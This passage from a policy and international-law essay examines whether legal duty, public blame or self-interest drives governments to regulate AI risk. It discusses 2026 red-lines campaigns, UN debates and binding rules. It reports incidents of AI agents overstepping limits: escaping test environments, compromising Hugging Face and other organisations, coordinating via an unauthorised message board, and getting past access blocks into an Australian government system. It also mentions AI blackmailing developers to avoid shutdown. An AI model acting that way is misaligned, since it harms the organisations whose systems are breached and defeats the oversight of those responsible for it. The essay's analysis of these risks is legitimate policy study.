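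An earlier episode looks more successful, though its effects do not seem to have lasted. In 2014 the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies. In 2015, while Washington was considering sanctions, the two governments agreed not to hack each other's companies to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. The security firm FireEye saw fewer break-ins by Chinese groups, but the decline had begun before the agreement, and China was also reorganising its armed forces. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. The threat of sanctions may have achieved more than the charges did.

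An accusation can be useful even if the accused state ignores it. According to Eichensehr (2020), the aims of naming an attacker include strengthening defences, deterring attacks and avoiding conflict. If one state published evidence that an AI system in another had tried to copy itself to other computers, laboratories elsewhere could check their own systems and networks for the same problem.

Eichensehr also discusses proposals for an international body to identify the states behind cyberattacks, and argues that it should supplement rather than replace the many governments and private groups that already do this work. The same argument applies to AI testing, since A could dismiss one foreign institute as biased more easily than several that agreed.

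Accusers also have a legal reason to show their evidence. A Just Security article explains that public accusations are one of the best sources of information about what states do in cyberspace. Inaccurate accusations could therefore distort customary law as well as harm the accused.

Katagiri's *Why international law and norms do little in preventing non-state cyber attacks* (2021) argues that the rules have failed mainly because they do not deal with what individual hackers and technology firms do. The duty of prevention partly meets this objection, since it requires A to supervise its company. But even if shame moves a minister to act, the minister still has to change what the company's engineers do.

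### Whether blame would work for AI

Public pressure seems to work best when outsiders can see what a government has done and judge it by a clear standard, and when the government cares about their opinion. AI development meets these conditions poorly. Careless training, unlike a massacre, may leave no evidence outside the company. Satellite images can show a large data centre but not whether anyone tests the system inside. Missing laws are easier to detect, because anyone can read a country's laws and see whether they require tests. Critics will therefore probably have more success with missing laws than with careless training.

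Reasonable care is also a vague standard, and much harder to judge from outside than a State Department grade or a promised percentage cut in emissions.

Supporters of public pressure can reply that governments and scientists could supply much of what is missing. Independent testers could publish results that let readers compare countries. Companies could report dangerous actions by their systems. As many scientists have urged, governments could agree on red lines, such as a ban on releasing any system that can copy itself to other computers without permission. A red line would give critics something like the trafficking watch list, because a country would either have crossed it or not.

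This is a good reply, but a company can train a system to do well on a published test without making it safer. Publicity can also penalise openness. Hafner-Burton reports that only three of the ten countries Amnesty criticised most in 2000 were among the eleven with the worst scores for political violence. The ten included Britain and the United States. Similarly, a country that reported its AI incidents honestly could look more dangerous than one that hid them. A fair ranking would have to penalise a government more for silence than for an accident it promptly disclosed.

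Better evidence and clearer rules would still not make A care. The United States could pressure other governments over trafficking partly because many of them valued its good opinion. On AI, the United States would be one of the main targets, and the only other country with similar influence is its rival. Kelley and Simmons point out that a ranking's influence also depends on its publisher's credibility. They expect a Swiss index of economic competitiveness to be more influential than a Russian one. An international panel of respected scientists might therefore be more effective than either power, though it would probably influence smaller countries with AI industries more than the two leaders.

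Pressure may also work too slowly. In the trafficking study, the effect of a first demotion on lawmaking was clearest after three years, but a company can train an AI system in months, so critics would have to persuade A to adopt safety rules before the dangerous project began.

Even if A responded quickly, it might change only its laws. It could claim credit for a licensing act on the day parliament passed it. Critics would need to know how many licences the regulator had refused, which test results had stopped a training run, and what unannounced inspections had found to judge whether the act had changed anything. A would resist publishing those facts much more than the text of a law, but a ranking that left them out could reward A for rules it never enforced.

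## How governments have acted on AI risk up to December 2026

Governments rarely give all their reasons for adopting a safety measure, so outsiders have to infer their motives. Officials may fear a foreign legal claim, believe they owe other countries a duty of care, want to avoid public blame, or worry for their own country after seeing what AI can do. Their stated reasons and the timing of a measure are clues, but the most useful clue may be whom it protects. A government that felt bound by a duty to its neighbours would presumably protect people abroad and warn other states about accidents. The record on AI up to December 2026 fits self-interest better than fear of a legal claim, though the evidence is thin.

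### The call for red lines

In September 2025, campaigners launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the UN General Assembly. It urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that no AI developer may cross, with robust enforcement. More than 200 public figures, including ten Nobel laureates, signed it, according to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026). The organisers' examples included bans on giving AI command of nuclear weapons and on using it for mass surveillance or to impersonate people, according to The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025).

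The signatories wanted a new agreement that would hold "all advanced AI providers" to shared thresholds, and did not accuse any government of already breaking the law. This approach was probably sensible, since a specific ban is harder to dispute than a duty of reasonable care. But it also let governments ignore the appeal without having to answer a legal accusation.

The Security Council debated AI the same week. Its members disagreed about whether to govern the technology centrally or leave it to national rules, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*. In early September 2026, less than four months before the deadline, The Next Web reported that there was no agreement on red lines.

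### The incidents of July 2026

Two disclosures in July 2026 made the danger from AI less hypothetical. On 21 July OpenAI reported that one of its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) had broken out of a test environment and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. On 30 July Anthropic reported that its model had reached the internet from a partner's test environment and compromised three organisations. The law firm Sparke Helmore describes both disclosures in a note on Australian criminal and privacy law.

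The UN's new scientific panel on AI later published an account of the Hugging Face attack. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), it described a swarm of OpenAI agents coordinating through an unauthorised message board. The panel had already found, in a preliminary report in July, that AI's abilities were growing faster than the understanding needed to govern them. UN Secretary-General António Guterres made much the same point that month at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva.

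The UN General Assembly set up the panel to advise on policy without prescribing it, so the panel cannot order a government to do anything. Its findings could still matter in a later legal dispute, because once the panel has described one escape in detail, a government will find it harder to claim it did not know AI agents could escape.

### A "particular obligation"

Volker Türk, the UN's High Commissioner for Human Rights, addressed the Human Rights Council in Geneva on 7 September 2026. He said he shared the concerns of people in the industry that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence. Euronews (2026) quotes him as saying that "countries hosting AI and those involved in its supply chains" needed to agree on red lines. He also wanted independent verification. In his view, an AI is too powerful if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers to avoid being switched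 off. A spokeswoman for his office cited the Hugging Face attack, according to The Nightly's *UN rights chief Volker Turk warns artificial intelligence could pose 'existential risk'*.

A week later Türk went further, writing in an open letter that the few states hosting leading AI companies have "a particular obligation" to make those companies act responsibly and to hold them accountable if they do not. According to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid 'existential risks'* (2026), he asked these states to require reports of serious incidents, verify what AI systems can do and make companies carry out human rights due diligence. He asked the United States and China, which he identified as the countries at the forefront, to align their rules so that competition did not lower standards.

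This comes close to the duty of prevention because it makes the host state answerable for supervising its companies. But Türk was relying on human rights law, where "due diligence" has a different meaning. His office had published a report on AI and human rights on 18 June. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* describes the report as centred on human rights due diligence, which means checking whether a system violates people's rights. CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle* adds that, according to the report, states must regulate private developers and should require independent audits. Those duties protect individuals, so they do not by themselves give a neighbouring government a claim for damage to its hospitals or power grid.

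Türk is also a UN official, and no state has to accept his view of the law. His letter is better evidence that people were discussing a host state's duty than that any host state believed it had one.

### How Washington and Beijing replied

The Trump administration had rejected global AI governance before the July incidents. On 25 June a State Department official, Jacob Helberg, presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity and said that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). The administration kept this position after the incidents. On 22 September Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States totally rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. He added that the country would watch the technology through the Department of Justice and lead "safely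 and responsibly", as Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported in *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026).

Trump accepted that someone should monitor AI, but he presented this as a national choice. That does not reveal what his lawyers think the United States owes other countries. A government might not mention legal responsibility because it is not worried about it, or because it is very worried and admitting that the duty exists could help a future claimant.

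China's public language was very different. On 15 September a foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, called for stronger safeguards to prevent AI from getting out of control. Guo pointed to a new version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, published the day before, and said that China supported the UN as the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). Guo was describing China's domestic choices and promising cooperation, which is not the same as saying that other states could complain if Chinese supervision failed. China also gives up little by supporting a UN process while the United States refuses to join one.

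### Pressure at the UN

Public pressure was considerable by late September. In the General Assembly's general debate, 128 of 194 statements mentioned AI, up from 5 statements four years earlier. On 23 September, France convened a Security Council meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. The Center on International Cooperation calls it the Council's first meeting specifically on those risks.

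The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic told the Council that governments needed to set safeguards. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, agreed that preventing disaster could not be left to the companies. He promised to seek a single set of global standards when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said worries about control were no reason to pause AI or constrain it with new global structures. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against powers seeking "digital hegemony" and promoted open-source models, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026).

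Gold (2026) argued in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that only the administration and its allies wanted AI to accelerate without government ground rules. If so, isolation did not make Trump soften his public position. This fits the research showing that powerful states can often defy criticism, but a few days is far too short to judge whether the pressure will work.

In the speeches that news agencies reported, leaders mostly asked for future rules. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, said that failing to regulate AI and the big technology companies would be an unforgivable omission. China Daily's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that Emmanuel Macron of France wanted countries to be able to audit AI models for themselves, but also said that France would take part in the race to build them. Macron has a reason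 to be careful about accusing countries that host frontier AI companies of breaking the law, since France plans to host such companies too and might one day face the same accusation.

### A channel for two countries

Four days after Trump's speech, the United States and China announced that they would set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents. They also agreed to hold a dialogue on AI in November, which the White House called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

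Fear of a legal claim is a poor explanation for this agreement. Neither country accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, and the short announcement in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) mentions neither legal duties nor compensation. Public blame may have played some part, since the agreement followed a week of UN speeches about AI. But Xi Jinping was in Washington for a three-day summit that also covered tariffs and rare earths, and officials had probably prepared much of the outcome before the speeches.

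Self-interest better explains why China and the United States agreed to set up an AI safety channel. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese government network, Beijing would urgently need to know whether it was an accident or an attack, and Washington would want Beijing to reach the right conclusion. At the same summit, the two governments also agreed to improve crisis communications between their armed forces, as ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Both steps reduce the risk that one side will misread the other.

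The channel also resembles the duty to notify in the 2001 articles on prevention, but that duty is owed to every state likely to be affected, and the United States and China promised to inform only each other. At the Security Council, the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, had asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared reporting mechanism. The company heads made similar requests, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). A reporting system open to all countries would be stronger evidence that governments thought they owed one another a warning.

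### Whom the binding rules protect

The European Union has gone furthest in turning limits on AI into binding law. Since 2 February 2025 its AI Act has banned practices such as social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. The Next Web points out that these bans all concern how people use AI. None is the kind of red line Türk wanted, which would limit what an AI system can do.

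The EU's AI Act addresses dangerous abilities by requiring companies that sell the most capable general-purpose models in the EU to assess and reduce "systemic risks" and report serious incidents. It defines a systemic risk as one with a significant impact on the EU market, which suggests that legislators were mainly protecting Europeans. People elsewhere probably benefit too, because a company is unlikely to build a less safe model just for them. But a model that a company tested in California and never put on the European market would probably fall outside these duties, even if it escaped.

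The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with more members than the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU signed it on the first day. Parties must ensure that AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and assess whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. Because these are international obligations, the convention is more relevant to state responsibility than a national statute.

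The convention's scope is a serious weakness when it comes to catastrophe. It does not cover national defence, and parties may exempt activities that protect their national security. It also generally excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The incidents of July 2026 happened during testing. A party might therefore have to supervise a chatbot used in a benefits office more closely than an unreleased model that could break into other people's computers. Parties have to settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, so one party cannot take another to court under the convention without its agreement.

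In the United States, bills before Congress in December 2026 would let the government block dangerous AI models. Such a law would give the government a practical way to fulfil its duty of prevention, whatever Congress's reasons for passing it. It would also make inaction harder to defend. If officials read a model's test results and allowed its release when they could have blocked it, another country could point to that decision rather than to a general lack of supervision. However, the bills impose no obligations until they become law, and the people drafting them answer most obviously to American voters.

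### An agent in an Australian government system

An incident in Australia is a small test of how a government reacts when a foreign AI company harms it. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine. According to the AI Incident Database, it got past repeated access blocks, entered a non-public part of a government website for statistics on Medicare (Australia's public health insurance scheme), and wrote files to an internal server.

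OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, twelve weeks later. According to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Breached Australia's Government Health Portal, PM Albanese Calls It 'Unacceptable'* (2026), the company said the agent had reached only aggregate data and file names, and no patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public while he was in New York for the UN meetings. He said in *Press conference* (Prime Minister of Australia, 2026) that investigators, with help from the country's signals intelligence agency, were checking which other government systems the agent had affected.

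Albanese called the breach "fundamentally unacceptable", according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). The criticism that news agencies reported was directed at OpenAI, for the intrusion and the slow disclosure. Australian diplomats may also have complained to the United States in private, as governments often do, especially with an ally.

Australia would have had difficulty bringing a legal claim against the United States, because it would have had to show that American officials had supervised OpenAI carelessly and knew or should have known that such agents might break into foreign systems. The intrusion took place a month before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, which helps the American defence. A government would have a better argument if an American agent entered its systems after July. The harm to Australia was also probably too slight to count as significant.

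The American government could not have warned Australia about an intrusion it had not heard of, even if it had wanted to. Compulsory incident reporting is therefore important, because a state that requires its companies to report escapes can warn other states. A claimant would also need evidence from the company. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, suggested at the Security Council that companies should have to share full records of their agents' actions.

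American authorities have looked into incidents of this kind under their own laws. After the attack on Hugging Face, attorneys general from 15 US states demanded that evidence be kept. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, opened an inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI. The inquiry could make the companies more careful, which would also benefit people in other countries. But the Commission decides whether a company treated consumers unfairly or deceived them, not what the United States owes Australia.

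### What silence can mean

If Australia never makes a legal claim, a sceptic could fairly cite this as a sign that state responsibility had little influence, since the government had a real intrusion to complain about and the world's attention, yet put its public pressure on the company. OpenAI could answer questions about the agent at once and change how it worked. A claim against the United States would have been slower and would have strained an alliance that matters far more to Australia than a statistics website.

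For those reasons, silence is weak evidence of what governments believe the law to be. Australia might think that the United States owes it a duty of care and still see no point in arguing about file names. In its 2018 conclusions on custom, the International Law Commission said that a failure to react can count as acceptance of a practice as law only if states were in a position to react and the circumstances called for it. A minor intrusion that an ally's company disclosed late hardly meets that test. An agent that shut down a hospital network might, and silence after such an incident would weaken the argument that states owe each other care over AI much more.

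Governments' silence is even weaker evidence about deterrence. If a lawyer's warning about foreign claims had led an American official to tighten a rule, the warning would probably be confidential, and foreign governments would have nothing to protest.

Australia could still send the United States a formal note about the June intrusion. In it, Australia could ask what supervision American law requires before a company connects an agent to the internet, and state that it regards reasonable supervision as a legal duty. If another agent got in after that, the United States would already have had official notice of the danger.
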